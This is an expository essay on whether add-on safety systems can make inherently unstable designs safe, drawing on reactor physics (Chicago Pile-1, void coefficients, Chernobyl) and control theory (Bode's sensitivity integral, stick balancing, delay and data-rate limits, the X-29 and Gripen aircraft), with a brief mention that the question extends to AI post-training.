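# Whether add-on safety systems can make an inherently unstable design safe

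## Unstable designs, safeguards and the reactor physics needed to judge them

An unstable design is a machine or process that, if left alone, moves further and further from its operating point after a small disturbance. Some nuclear reactors behave this way over part of their power range, because boiling in their cooling water raises their power, which boils more water. Some aircraft are also unstable, so once the nose starts to rise, it keeps rising. An add-on safeguard is a device, program or rule that limits a hazard without changing the process that creates it. Control engineers and nuclear engineers have long argued over how far such safeguards can make an unstable design safe, and when the design itself has to change. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence, where developers shape a model's conduct mostly in post-training, after the model has learned from a large body of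 text.

Reactors are a good place to begin because physicists can write a reactor's feedback as an equation, measure its terms, and compare the result with an operating record that starts in 1942. Understanding that record requires a little control theory and reactor physics.

### Feedback, stability and doubling time

Feedback occurs when the result of a change affects the change itself. Negative feedback reduces the change. When a room gets too warm, for example, the thermostat cuts the heating and the room cools. Positive feedback amplifies the change, as when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a cough, the loudspeaker plays it back louder, and the microphone picks it up again, so the sound quickly builds to a howl.

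Suppose the sound takes a hundredth of a second to go round the loop and returns 10 per cent stronger. The loop gain, which is the size of a disturbance after one trip round the loop divided by its size before, is then 1.1. The cough doubles in a little over seven trips, or about 0.07 seconds, and after one second it would be nearly 14,000 times as strong if the amplifier could keep up. If the volume is lower and the gain is 0.9, each return is weaker than the last, and the total, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, never exceeds ten times the original cough. The feedback is still positive and still amplifies the cough, but runaway growth needs a loop gain above one.

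For a process that grows smoothly, the matching equation is

dx/dt = px

Here x is the size of the disturbance, t is time, and p is the growth rate. The solution is x(t) = x₀e^(pt), where x₀ is the initial size. If p is negative, the disturbance dies away and the system is stable. If p is positive, it grows exponentially and the system is unstable. The doubling time is (ln 2)/p, or about 0.69/p, whatever the size of x. Ten doublings multiply a disturbance by about a thousand, and twenty multiply it by about a million.

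This is why the doubling time matters so much in designing a safeguard. If a safeguard takes five doubling times to detect a disturbance and act on it, the disturbance will have grown to 32 times its size by then. Growth in real machines does eventually slow and stop, as it does when the amplifier reaches full output, but that limit may be well above the level at which something breaks.

### Instability is one hazard among several

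Stein (2003), the printed version of a lecture first given to control engineers in 1989, treats "unstable" as a synonym for "dangerous" but admits that the match is loose. The difference matters when judging safeguards. The howling microphone is unstable but does little harm. A reactor can be stable and still be dangerous long after its operators have shut it down, because splitting uranium leaves radioactive fragments in the fuel that give off heat as they decay. Stopping the chain reaction does not stop this decay heat. It fades by itself and never runs away in the sense of the equation above, but fuel without cooling will still overheat.

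A safeguard against a growing disturbance has to act quickly, while one against decay heat can start more slowly but has to keep working for a long time, possibly through a power failure.

Much of the vocabulary for classifying safeguards comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) aimed to clarify terms that reactor designers were using loosely and sometimes inconsistently. It lists the hazards inherent in a nuclear plant: fission products and their decay heat; excess reactivity that could cause a power surge; and energy that could be released by high temperatures, high pressures or chemical reactions. It defines inherent safety as the elimination of such a hazard through the choice of materials and design concept. For example, a plant with no combustible materials is inherently safe against fire, whatever else goes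 wrong.

The agency calls a safety characteristic inherent only if it cannot fail, so the term applies to one hazard at a time. It advises against calling any power reactor "inherently safe", since eliminating every hazard appears impossible at practical sizes. One of its tests for a definition was that nobody could have used it to call Three Mile Island or Chernobyl inherently safe before their accidents. Engineers often use the phrase more loosely, for any safety that comes from a design's physics or make-up and doesn't depend on switching something on. A reactor whose power falls when it overheats is inherently safe only in this looser sense, because the feedback makes a power surge less likely or smaller but doesn't rule it out.

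Where a hazard remains, designers add active or passive engineered systems. An active system, such as a motor-driven pump, relies on outside power, signals or forces. A passive system relies on natural laws, properties of materials and stored energy. The IAEA divides passive systems into four grades.

| Category | What may move | Outside signal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | None | The metal cladding around the fuel |
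| B | Fluids | None | Cooling by natural circulation into a pool of water |
| C | Fluids and mechanical parts | None | A spring-loaded relief valve |
| D | Fluids and mechanical parts | Allowed, to start the process only | Control rods that fall by gravity after an automatic trip signal |

An early draft of these definitions described a passive device as one with no moving parts. That would have excluded the check valve, a flap that lets fluid through one way only, unless the text made an exception for it. Some members of the drafting group resisted an exception because they doubted that check valves were reliable enough. The group settled on defining "passive" as independent of outside inputs and left reliability out of the definition. A passive device can still jam, crack or be sabotaged, and its category is not a measure of how often that happens. The agency also acknowledges that active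 systems have an advantage, because their variable controls allow a more precise response, which can be valuable in the middle of an accident.

A reactor's control system and shutdown system do different jobs. The control system works continuously, making small corrections to hold power at the level the operators want. The shutdown system stops the chain reaction quickly when a measurement crosses a limit, an action operators call a scram or trip. A reactor can have this second line of defence because stopping the chain reaction is possible and, decay heat aside, safe. An unstable aircraft in flight has no equivalent, because its instability goes uncorrected once its controller is switched off.

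### Neutrons, prompt and delayed

A reactor is a feedback loop. A neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, which releases heat and two or three new neutrons, and some of those split more nuclei. *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a US Department of Energy training text, defines the effective multiplication factor, k, as the number of neutrons produced by fission in one generation divided by the number lost to absorption and leakage in the previous generation. This factor is the reactor's loop gain. When k is exactly 1, the reaction sustains itself and the reactor is critical. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the text's worked example, 1,000 neutrons with k at 1.002 become 1,105 after fifty generations.

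Engineers usually work with reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, which is zero when the reactor is critical and positive when power is rising. They often express it in hundred-thousandths (pcm), so a k of 1.002 is about 200 pcm.

How fast power rises depends on how long a generation lasts. Mercier and Borysenko (2023) write the growth of reactor power n as

dn/dt = (ρ/τ)n

where τ is the effective lifetime of a neutron. It is the earlier equation with p = ρ/τ: reactivity in the numerator, lifetime in the denominator. A short lifetime makes even a small excess of reactivity dangerous.

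Almost all fission neutrons are prompt, meaning they leave the splitting nucleus within about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. A few are delayed and come out later, when certain fission fragments decay. According to *Reactor dynamics*, a reference page on reactor physics, each fission of uranium-235 yields 2.43 neutrons on average, of which 0.01585, or about 0.65 per cent, are delayed.

This small minority of neutrons determines how fast the power changes. In a graphite reactor, a prompt neutron lives for something like a millisecond before it causes another fission or is lost. Delayed neutrons arrive some 13 seconds late on average. Averaged over all neutrons, the delay is 0.0065 × 13, or about 0.085 seconds, which lengthens the effective lifetime roughly 85-fold. As long as the reaction needs delayed neutrons to reach k = 1, their delay limits how fast it can grow. DOE's *Reactor Kinetics* (1993) credits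 this dependence with making the rate of change of power controllable at all. If k exceeds 1 by more than about 0.65 per cent, a threshold called prompt criticality, prompt neutrons alone can sustain growth, and their millisecond lifetime determines how fast the power rises.

### The Chicago Pile-1 run

Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, tested this arithmetic. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built it under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago in the autumn of 1942. It was a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide set into it. The graphite was the moderator, the material that slows neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones.

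The group could watch the loop gain rise as the stack grew. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and a pile with k below 1 multiplies them up to a fixed level, as the microphone did with its gain at 0.9. Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) gives the activity of an indium foil placed near the centre: 42 counts a minute with 15 layers in place, 1,940 with 47, and 12,400 with 54. The group could extrapolate from such readings to predict the layer at which k would reach 1, which turned out to be about the 56th. They added one more layer, and k was about 1.0006 when all the strips of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, were out of the pile.

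On 2 December they let it run. How fast the intensity rose is less certain than popular accounts suggest. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the radioactivity doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes, which multiplies it by about 16,000. But Fermi's own report states that the intensity roughly doubled every minute with the cadmium fully out, and a few lines later gives a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. A relaxation time normally means the time to grow by a factor of e, or 2.72. (Reactor engineers call this the period, and the *Reactor Kinetics Summary* of a US training handbook distinguishes it from the doubling time.) Growth by a factor of e in two minutes means a doubling time of about 83 seconds and growth by a factor of 1.65 in one minute, which Fermi may have rounded to 2.

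The two-minute doubling probably comes from Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, which explains "relaxation time" as the time for the intensity to double. The physics fits Fermi's figures better. Dividing the effective lifetime of 0.085 seconds by a reactivity of 0.0006 gives about 140 seconds for growth by a factor of e, or a doubling in a little over a minute and a half. The difference is harmless for most purposes, but it affects the famous total, because 28 minutes of growth at 83 seconds per doubling would multiply the intensity by more than a million.

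If every neutron were prompt, with a lifetime of a millisecond, p would be 0.0006/0.001 = 0.6 per second and the intensity would double every 1.2 seconds. In ten seconds it would grow four-hundredfold. The safeguards would have less time to act, although the pile, the rods and k would be the same as before.

That gave operators ample time to control the reactor. Fermi reports that the relaxation time was about four hours when one of the control strips was a centimetre from the critical position. An operator could hold the intensity steady by moving a rod a centimetre or two now and then, mainly to compensate for changes in atmospheric pressure. Two electric motors also moved an automatic control rod, pushing it in when the intensity rose above the desired level and drawing it out when the intensity fell below that level.

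The pile had separate shutdown equipment. A magnetic catch held two safety rods outside the pile, and if the neutron intensity passed a set limit, the catch released the rods and weights pulled them in. This would be close to category D in the IAEA's later scheme, a passive action with an outside trigger. Any single cadmium strip was enough to bring the pile below critical. A physicist named Hilberry also stood by with an axe to cut a rope, and later recalled feeling silly, in an account preserved by Argonne National Laboratory. The automatic device ended the first run at about half a watt.

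*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* credits the good outcome to Fermi's understanding of the reaction more than to his equipment, but it adds that people could not have reacted in time if some unknown effect of rising intensity had pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02. At 1.02 the excess is 2 per cent, well past the 0.65 per cent that the delayed neutrons govern. With a neutron lifetime of one millisecond, the remaining 1.35 per cent gives a doubling time of about a twentieth of a second, so Hilberry's axe, a reasonable safeguard at 1.0006, would have been useless.

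### Why boiling can lower or raise the power

Chicago Pile-1 ran at half a watt, which hardly warmed its several hundred tonnes of graphite and uranium, so it never tested the feedback that heat produces in a reactor. In a power reactor, this feedback determines whether the design is stable. Reisch (2007), in *A Nuclear Reactor*, calls the equations of neutron growth inherently unstable and says the stabilising influences come from the fuel and the moderator. Engineers describe each influence by a coefficient, the change in reactivity for a given change in a property of the core. A negative coefficient means negative feedback.

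The fuel-temperature coefficient acts fastest. Most of the uranium in ordinary fuel is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons of certain energies as they slow down. When the fuel heats up, its nuclei vibrate faster and the bands of energy at which they capture neutrons widen (the Doppler effect). The nuclei then capture more neutrons, and reactivity falls. The effect begins at once because the heat originates in the fuel, whereas heat takes seconds to reach the moderator. For that reason, DOE generally considers a negative fuel coefficient more important than a negative moderator coefficient.

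The void coefficient describes how reactivity changes when coolant turns to steam. Water slows neutrons, which helps the reaction, but it also absorbs some of them, which hinders it. Boiling removes water and weakens both effects, so the sign of the coefficient depends on which change is larger. In an ordinary water-cooled reactor, the water is both coolant and moderator, and designers deliberately use somewhat less of it than would give the highest k. In such an under-moderated core, losing water reduces the slowing of neutrons enough to outweigh the drop in absorption, so reactivity falls and limits further boiling. If the core had too much water, hotter, thinner water would raise reactivity, which would raise power and heat the water further.

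In the RBMK, the Soviet reactor type at Chernobyl, graphite is the moderator and ordinary water only carries heat away. When the water boils, the graphite still slows the neutrons and the core mainly loses an absorber, so reactivity rises. Mercier and Borysenko use a figure of up to +2,500 pcm for complete loss of water from an RBMK as it stood before the 1986 accident, compared with −1,000 pcm from the fuel's Doppler effect at full power.

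Heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind, can lead to a similar result, particularly where the moderator sits in a separate vessel from the coolant. Boiling in the coolant then leaves most of the moderation intact, and smaller effects determine whether reactivity rises or falls. In the 1960s, Reisch studied a planned Swedish boiling heavy-water reactor whose coefficients were still uncertain. He found that with some values a small disturbance produced growing oscillations in power, and with others a runaway rise.

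Mercier and Borysenko show how the sign of the feedback affects the growth equation when reactivity changes with power. Suppose an operator withdraws a rod to add a little reactivity. If the feedback is negative at every power level, reactivity falls to zero as power rises, and the reactor settles at a new level without any further action. With a feedback of −1,000 pcm spread evenly over the whole power range, adding 100 pcm would raise power by a tenth of full power. If the feedback is positive, each rise in power adds reactivity, so the doubling time gets shorter, while a small decrease sends power towards zero. They calculated that the RBMK had positive feedback at low power and negative feedback at high power, so the same reactor could be stable or unstable depending on its power level.

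### Three answers

The most sweeping answer is that add-on safeguards can never be enough for an inherently unsafe design. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) draws this lesson from Chernobyl and applies it to AI. The IAEA's definitions partly support it, since any engineered system can fail in principle, however small the chance, while a hazard that the design has eliminated cannot return. But the same definitions also count against a strict "never", because no practical power reactor eliminates all its hazards, so every reactor, stable or not, depends on engineered systems for something. Anyone who defends this answer needs to explain why safeguards against instability can never be enough when safeguards against decay heat are acceptable.

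Control engineers tend to say that an add-on safety system can make an unstable design safe if certain requirements hold. Stein names three facts about unstable systems: they are harder to control than stable ones by a calculable amount, their controllers must work all the time, and even a good controller keeps them stable only within a limited range around the operating point. These facts set requirements on speed, reliability and the size of disturbance the machine may meet, respectively. It is hard to know before the machine runs that all of these hold and will keep holding, though Fermi knew his reactor's k to the fourth decimal place.

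Another answer is that add-ons can make an unstable design safe, but changing the design would have cost less than the spare equipment, testing, maintenance and trained staff they require. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz put this idea in the title of his book on chemical works, *Cheaper, Safer Plants*, which the IAEA's drafters recommended to their readers. The IAEA itself expected simpler reactors that relied less on active systems to cost less to build and run, though those reactors had not yet been built. For a machine that already exists, add-ons may be cheaper, because the cost of changing the design then includes the price of the old machine.

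## What it takes to hold an unstable machine steady from outside

Much of what engineers know about holding unstable machines steady comes from aircraft. Designers have made some aircraft unstable on purpose, fitted them with controllers, and measured in flight how much margin remained. Gunter Stein drew on this work in *Respect the Unstable* (1989), a talk at a control conference in which he presented his three facts about the difficulty, reliability and limited range of such control. He worked at Honeywell, which had supplied the control hardware and software for the X-29, one of the most unstable aircraft ever flown.

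### Why designers make aircraft unstable

The lift on an aircraft acts as if concentrated at one point, the centre of pressure. If this point is behind the centre of gravity, a gust that raises the nose also increases the lift, and the extra lift turns the nose back down. If it is ahead, the extra lift pushes the nose up further and the motion grows, a condition engineers call static instability.

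The stable layout reduces performance. Lift acts behind the centre of gravity and would tip the nose down, so the tail has to push down to balance it. That push works against the lift from the wings, and the aircraft also has to carry the tail's weight. Stein explained that these penalties shrink as the aircraft becomes less stable, and that it also manoeuvres better and responds faster to commands. The Wright brothers flew an unstable aeroplane by hand, but most later designers kept to stable layouts until automatic controls were good enough to do the balancing.

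Grumman built two X-29s to test several new technologies, including forward-swept wings and a pair of small wings near the nose. The designers wanted slight instability at supersonic speed. But the centre of pressure moves backwards as an aircraft passes the speed of sound, so an aircraft that is slightly unstable above that speed is much more unstable below it. In some subsonic conditions, the X-29's growth rate p was as high as 6 per second (also written 6 rad/s), which means a disturbance doubled in 0.12 seconds.

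### Bode's sensitivity integral

The calculation behind Stein's first fact starts from a theorem that the American engineer Hendrik Bode published in 1945 for the design of feedback amplifiers. It concerns the sensitivity function, S, which compares a machine's response to a disturbance with and without feedback. A disturbance such as a gust is a mixture of waves of different frequencies, and S has a value at each frequency. Where its size is 0.1, feedback cuts the disturbance to a tenth. Where its size is 2, feedback doubles the disturbance. The definition is

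S = 1/(1 + L)

where L describes what happens to a wave in one trip round the loop. L resembles the loop gain of the microphone and loudspeaker, but it also records the wave's timing, and a controller subtracts the returning wave instead of adding it. If L equals −1, the subtraction becomes an addition, the wave sustains itself, and S becomes infinite. A large S therefore means that the loop is close to instability.

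For a loop whose parts are all stable on their own, Bode's integral is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0

and for a loop with unstable parts it is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pᵢ)

Here ω is frequency in radians per second (one cycle per second is 6.28 rad/s), j is the square root of −1, and |S(jω)| is the size of S at frequency ω. Its natural logarithm, ln|S(jω)|, is negative where feedback shrinks a disturbance and positive where it enlarges one. Each pᵢ describes the growth of one unstable motion and any oscillation in it, Re keeps only the growth rate, and Σ adds the growth rates together. The result holds for any linear controller that stabilises the machine, as long as the loop's response falls off fast enough at high frequencies.

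When the machine is stable, improvement at some frequencies exactly cancels deterioration at others, but when it is unstable, deterioration always exceeds improvement, and the excess rises with the instability's growth rate. Stein called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it.

The trade-off matters even for stable machines. In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy calculated it for a satellite's reaction wheel, which turns the satellite by speeding up or slowing down. When they raised the controller's bandwidth from 0.5 to 1.5 times its nominal value, it cancelled slow disturbances such as steady friction better. But the peak of S rose from 1.34 to 3.29, so the satellite coped worse with disturbances at around 1 to 2 rad/s. They concluded that a satellite may point most accurately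 with a less vigorous controller than the usual margins allow.

Nearly all the deterioration has to fit below the available bandwidth, Ωₐ, which is the highest frequency at which the plant and its controller still respond as designed. Because the integral extends to infinite frequency, the deterioration could in theory be spread thinly enough over the high frequencies to do no harm. Stein argued that the loop would then have to respond very precisely over that entire range, which no hardware can do, since actuators lag, computers sample at intervals, and structures bend.

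### Why a short stick is harder to balance than a long one

A stick balanced upright on the palm has nearly the same equation of motion as an unstable aircraft. If all its weight is at the top, its growth rate is

p = √(g/ℓ)

where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s², and ℓ is the stick's length. A one-metre stick has a p of about 3.1 per second and a 15-centimetre stick about 8.1, so the short one falls much faster.

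Stein put a person's available bandwidth at about 2 cycles per second, or 12.6 rad/s, because of the limits on human perception, thought and movement. If the person spreads the deterioration evenly below that frequency, Bode's integral reduces to Ωₐ ln S = πp, and the smallest achievable sensitivity is

S = exp(πp/Ωₐ)

That comes to about 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 3.2 for 45 centimetres and 7.5 for 15 centimetres. Only the ratio of p to Ωₐ appears in the formula, so a stick too short for a person to balance may be easy for a faster machine. Stein's curves rise steeply below about 45 centimetres. At such lengths the loop is so close to instability that small errors of the hand can make the stick fall.

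In *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, Leong and Doyle (2016) derived a related limit from the delay between seeing and moving. A controller that acts τ seconds late, whatever rule it follows, amplifies measurement errors by a factor of at least exp(pτ) at its worst frequency, where p is the rate at which the instability grows. With a human delay of 0.3 seconds, this minimum is about 2.6 for a one-metre stick and 11 for a 15-centimetre one. They calculated that weight hardly affects the difficulty, so a 20-kilogram gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick, although it is more tiring to hold.

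Where the person looks matters a great deal. Someone who watches a point below the top of the stick, with a cap blocking the view of the rest, can miss movements in which that point stays nearly still while the stick swings. This raises the smallest possible amplification by a further factor of |(p + q)/(p − q)|, where q = √(g/(ℓ − ℓ₀)) and ℓ₀ is the height of the point watched. For someone looking halfway up a one-metre stick, the extra factor is nearly six. A badly placed sensor can therefore do more harm than a considerably faster instability. No control rule can get below this minimum, so an engineer who finds it too high has to change the machine, the delay or the sensor.

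### Working out the X-29's margins

At p = 6, flying the X-29 by hand would be like balancing a stick about 27 centimetres long. Its automatic controls were faster than a person, and Stein estimated their speed by checking each part of the loop. The sensors were usable to at least 120 rad/s, the airflow over the control surfaces to about 100, and the hydraulic actuators to about 70. The flight computers and the bending of the fuselage both limited the loop to about 40 rad/s, so he took Ωₐ as 40.

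The designers also wanted the aircraft to follow commands well up to about 3 rad/s, which engineers call the performance bandwidth, Ω₁. In Stein's idealised curve, S rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, stays flat at its peak value M up to Ωₐ, and equals 1 beyond that. In 2025 Jared Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, a NASA paper, wrote out the integral of this curve in three parts:

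- from 0 to Ω₁, it is Ω₁(ln M − 1);
- from Ω₁ to Ωₐ, it is (Ωₐ − Ω₁) ln M;
- beyond Ωₐ, it is zero, because ln 1 = 0.

The parts must add up to πp, which gives

M = exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ)

For the X-29, M = exp((6π + 3)/40), or about 1.73. (Stein printed about 1.75.)

The US military specification required a phase margin of 45 degrees. Phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. A peak of M guarantees a phase margin of at least 2 arcsin(1/(2M)), which is about 34 degrees here. When Stein replaced the idealised curve with a smooth one that an engineer could build, the largest phase margin he obtained was 35 degrees.

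In one flight condition that Grauer modelled, at nine-tenths of the speed of sound and 8,000 feet, the X-29 had a phase margin of 35 degrees at 14.3 rad/s. An extra delay of 43 milliseconds would have reduced that margin to zero. A margin of 45 degrees at the same frequency would have allowed 55 milliseconds.

Several design teams looked for a controller that would meet the specification and argued for years over what the others were doing wrong, but none found an acceptable one. The formula shows how far off they were. Guaranteeing 45 degrees requires a peak of no more than 1.31. With the other figures unchanged, the available bandwidth would have to be about 82 rad/s, twice the actual figure, or the growth rate about 2.5 instead of 6.

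The X-29 flew because it was allowed smaller stability margins than the specification required, which left less reserve against errors in the engineers' models. The aircraft itself remained just as unstable. Engineers measured the margins in flight, and Stein found that the results closely matched his calculated curve. Grauer's reconstruction is less favourable, giving a peak sensitivity of 2.7 for the main control system in the flight condition just described, well above the ideal 1.73.

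Grauer also concluded that Stein's bandwidth figure was right but his explanation for it was wrong. The limit came mainly from the actuators, which began to lag at about 20 rad/s, and from how the control program handled that lag. The computer sampled fast enough, and the structure's first bending motion, at about 70 rad/s in NASA's records, was too high to be the main limit. In one of Grauer's models, sensors and filters reduced the available bandwidth from 25 to 16 rad/s. A lead network, which makes up for lag by responding to the trend in a signal, then raised it to 40 rad/s.

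Stein treated available bandwidth as a property of the hardware alone, so this correction makes good control design more valuable than he acknowledged. It does not change Bode's integral, which came to 9.5872 in all three versions of the model, or π times the model's growth rate of 3.0517.

From his X-29 calculations, Stein derived a rule of thumb that available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate. The X-29's ratio was 6.7. The rule is only approximate. An aircraft with a growth rate of 4 that otherwise matched the X-29 would satisfy it, but its peak would still be about 1.48, too high to guarantee a 45-degree phase margin.

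### How much delay a controller can tolerate

Suppose a controller pushes back against a disturbance x in proportion to its size, but acts on a measurement that is τ seconds old. The simplest unstable machine then follows

dx/dt = px(t) − kx(t − τ)

where k is the strength of the correction. It has to be larger than p, because otherwise the correction is weaker than the growth. But a strong correction based on an old measurement overshoots, and if k is too large, each overshoot exceeds the last. At the upper limit for k, the machine oscillates steadily at a frequency satisfying tan(ωτ) = ω/p. Because the tangent of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees is always larger than the angle itself in radians, this equation has a solution in that range only if pτ is less than 1. As pτ approaches 1, the range of workable k shrinks to nothing. In other words, the delay has to be shorter than 1.44 doubling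 times.

Other machines and controllers have somewhat looser limits. *All-stabilizing proportional controllers for first-order bi-proper systems with time delay* (2016) covers machines that have one unstable motion and respond to the controller partly without delay. Under proportional control, the longest delay these machines can tolerate is between 1/p and 2/p. If they are non-minimum phase, which makes them harder to control, it is between zero and 1/p.

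Middleton and Miller (2007) proved in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* that if a machine's disturbances grow exponentially, every linear controller with fixed settings has a finite limit on the delay it can tolerate. Other researchers had already shown that controllers whose settings vary over time can tolerate any delay in theory. But even those controllers can't respond to a disturbance until the delay τ has passed. By then, a disturbance with growth rate p has grown by a factor of exp(pτ), which is nearly 150 when pτ = 5.

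Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, tested the effect of delay on 27 people, who used a computer mouse to balance a simulated stick. For a uniform stick and a controller that responds to both angle and speed, theory puts the shortest length that anyone can balance at

ℓ = (3/4)gτ²

so doubling the delay should quadruple it. The computer and screen added about 0.12 seconds to each person's own reaction time, and the experimenters then added more in steps of 0.05 seconds. They drew every stick at the same height on the screen, whatever its simulated length. The shortest stick that people could balance did grow with the square of the delay.

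The formula assumes a perfectly tuned controller. In one calculation by Kovacs and colleagues, allowing for a 10 per cent error in the strength of the response to angle raised the shortest length from 0.71 to 1.67 metres. A controller that works in theory may therefore fail if the designer knows the machine or the controller only approximately.

The stick formula is equivalent to pτ < √2, which for the X-29 would require a delay below 0.24 seconds. Leong and Doyle use 0.3 seconds as a typical human delay. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* cites earlier estimates of 0.08 to 0.22 seconds for balancing a stick on a fingertip. A pilot would therefore be working close to the limit or beyond it, which fits Stein's judgement that nobody could be expected to fly the X-29 unaided for long.

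### How much information a controller needs

A controller also needs enough information about the machine's state. Suppose it knows only that x lies within a certain range. That range doubles with every doubling time, and one bit of measurement, enough to tell which half of the range x is in, halves it again. So the controller needs at least one bit per doubling time, or

p/ln 2 bits per second

This is the data-rate theorem. *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues, 2016) states it in this continuous-time form. For the X-29 at p = 6, the minimum is 6/ln 2, or about 8.7 bits per second.

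*Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) traces the theorem's development. The first results covered machines with a single unstable motion. For disturbances that stay within fixed bounds, Tatikonda and Mitter extended the results to machines with several unstable motions, whose requirements add up. Nair and Evans showed that the same threshold applies when random disturbances have no upper bound, if the aim is to keep the average squared deviation finite.

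A controller needs more information to shrink an error than to keep it finite. Khojasteh and colleagues show that if an error would otherwise grow at a rate p, making it shrink at a rate σ takes at least (p + σ)/ln 2 bits per second. To make the X-29's errors shrink as fast as they would otherwise grow, its controller would need about 17 bits per second. The limits in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) depend on both how unstable the machine is and how uncertain its parameters are.

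A flight computer that sends one eight-bit number 40 times a second delivers 320 bits per second, far above the theorem's minimum for the X-29, so bandwidth was by far the tighter constraint. The theorem matters more where a safeguard receives only occasional or summary reports.

The timing of even a sparse signal can carry information beyond its bits. If a sensor transmits only when the controller's error reaches an agreed threshold, the moment of transmission reveals the size of the error, and a single bit can give its direction. Khojasteh and colleagues found that if the message arrives quickly enough, any transmission rate above zero can stabilise a machine that has no other disturbances. The advantage shrinks as the delay grows, because the machine's state has changed by the time the message arrives. Once the delay reaches one doubling time, the sensor has to send at least as many bits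 as the data-rate theorem requires.

The cyberneticist Ross Ashby had stated a broader principle, the law of requisite variety. As Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* puts it, a regulator must have at least as much variety as the system it regulates. Variety here means the number of different states or actions available. If ten disturbances each need a different response and the regulator has only four responses, at least six will go uncorrected. Ashby's law applies to far more systems than the data-rate theorem, but it doesn't specify how quickly a regulator must act.

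Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* also raises the objection to Ashby's law that buffering can reduce variety without any choice of response, as a thick wall evens out the temperature of a house. Its example is a bacterium that copes with many different surroundings using only two actions, moving at random more often or less often. Ashby's law is therefore best read as a limit on regulators that must match each disturbance with its own response. The fuel-temperature feedback in a reactor does not need different responses, because it opposes a power rise in the same way whatever the cause.

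### What happens when the controller stops

Stein stated his second fact bluntly for aircraft: "if the controller fails, you eject or you die." At p = 6, an uncorrected error of a tenth of a degree in the X-29's pitch would grow to ten degrees in less than 0.8 seconds, which is too little time to diagnose a fault and restart a computer.

A partial failure can be just as dangerous. Weakening the correction usually makes control of a stable machine sluggish, but in an unstable machine the correction has a lower limit as well as an upper one, and below it deviations grow faster than the system can correct them. For the flight condition with the 35-degree margin, Grauer's figures imply that the X-29 would have become unstable if its loop gain had fallen below about 46 per cent of the design value or risen above about 178 per cent.

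Stein estimated that even the best electronic equipment fails once in every 1,000 to 10,000 hours of operation. Engineers reduce the risk by duplicating the equipment in channels that vote, which helps as long as the channels don't share a fault. The X-29 had three digital channels, backed up by three analogue ones with simpler control laws.

The Airbus A320, like the X-29, has electronic connections between the pilot's controls and the main control surfaces, but it is statically stable. Stein noted that if those connections failed, the aircraft could continue to cruise and the crew could bring it down with a limited mechanical system. Losing the controls just before touchdown in an automatic landing could still be catastrophic. The stable design still needs a reliable controller, but for most of the flight it gives the crew time that an X-29 pilot would not have had.

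### Large disturbances and slow actuators

The third fact follows from the growth equation once the correction has a maximum size, U. If

dx/dt = px + u, with |u| ≤ U

then a disturbance larger than U/p keeps growing even under full correction, because px exceeds anything the controller can apply. The machine is stable only inside that range. Delay shrinks the range further, because a disturbance grows by exp(pτ) before the correction begins. At p = 6, a delay of a tenth of a second reduces the largest recoverable disturbance by about 45 per cent. No control rule can recover the machine beyond this boundary, so engineers have to limit the commands that an operator can give and check that the worst outside disturbance also stays within it.

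Limits on actuator speed have a similar effect. An actuator swinging back and forth has to move faster if the swings are larger or more frequent. One with a top speed of 60 degrees per second can follow swings of 1.5 degrees either way up to 40 rad/s, but swings of 3 degrees only up to 20 rad/s. So available bandwidth roughly falls as commands get larger. Halving the X-29's bandwidth to 20 rad/s would raise the smallest possible sensitivity peak from 1.73 to about 3.

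Stein simulated an X-29 controller with limits on how fast the aircraft's control surfaces could move. The aircraft followed small commands, though it overshot them by about 100 per cent. Once larger commands drove the surfaces to their top speed, a very small further increase sent the aircraft out of control. A pilot who had tested only moderate commands would have had little warning of this.

Saab's Gripen fighter had the same problem in flight. Its instability grew about half as fast as the X-29's, and it also had three digital channels with three analogue backups. On 2 February 1989 a prototype crashed on landing during one of its first test flights, and the pilot escaped with minor injuries. According to Stein, investigators attributed the accident to unstable oscillations in which the actuators reached their limits. Saab redesigned the control laws, but a second aircraft crashed in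 August 1993 from similar causes. A prototype of the American F-22 fighter also went into unstable oscillations in 1992, and Stein wrote that it barely avoided destruction.

The Gripen's growth rate was lower than the X-29's, so growth rate alone does not explain the difference in their records. More backup channels would not have helped either, since the early reports suggested that the Gripen's control hardware had worked properly. Reprogramming helped, but it involved a trade-off. Stein reasoned that designers could allow for slow actuators by assuming a lower available bandwidth, but that by Bode's integral the aircraft would then handle disturbances less well. He interpreted the Chernobyl accident similarly, arguing that the control rods had too little effect and moved too slowly.

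### The flight record and the X-59

Saab's second redesign of the Gripen worked, and the company had delivered 30 aircraft by 1996. The Gripen and the F-22 both went on to long service. The two X-29s completed 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992 without an accident. These aircraft show that add-on controls can sometimes make an unstable design safe enough to use, at least for military aircraft.

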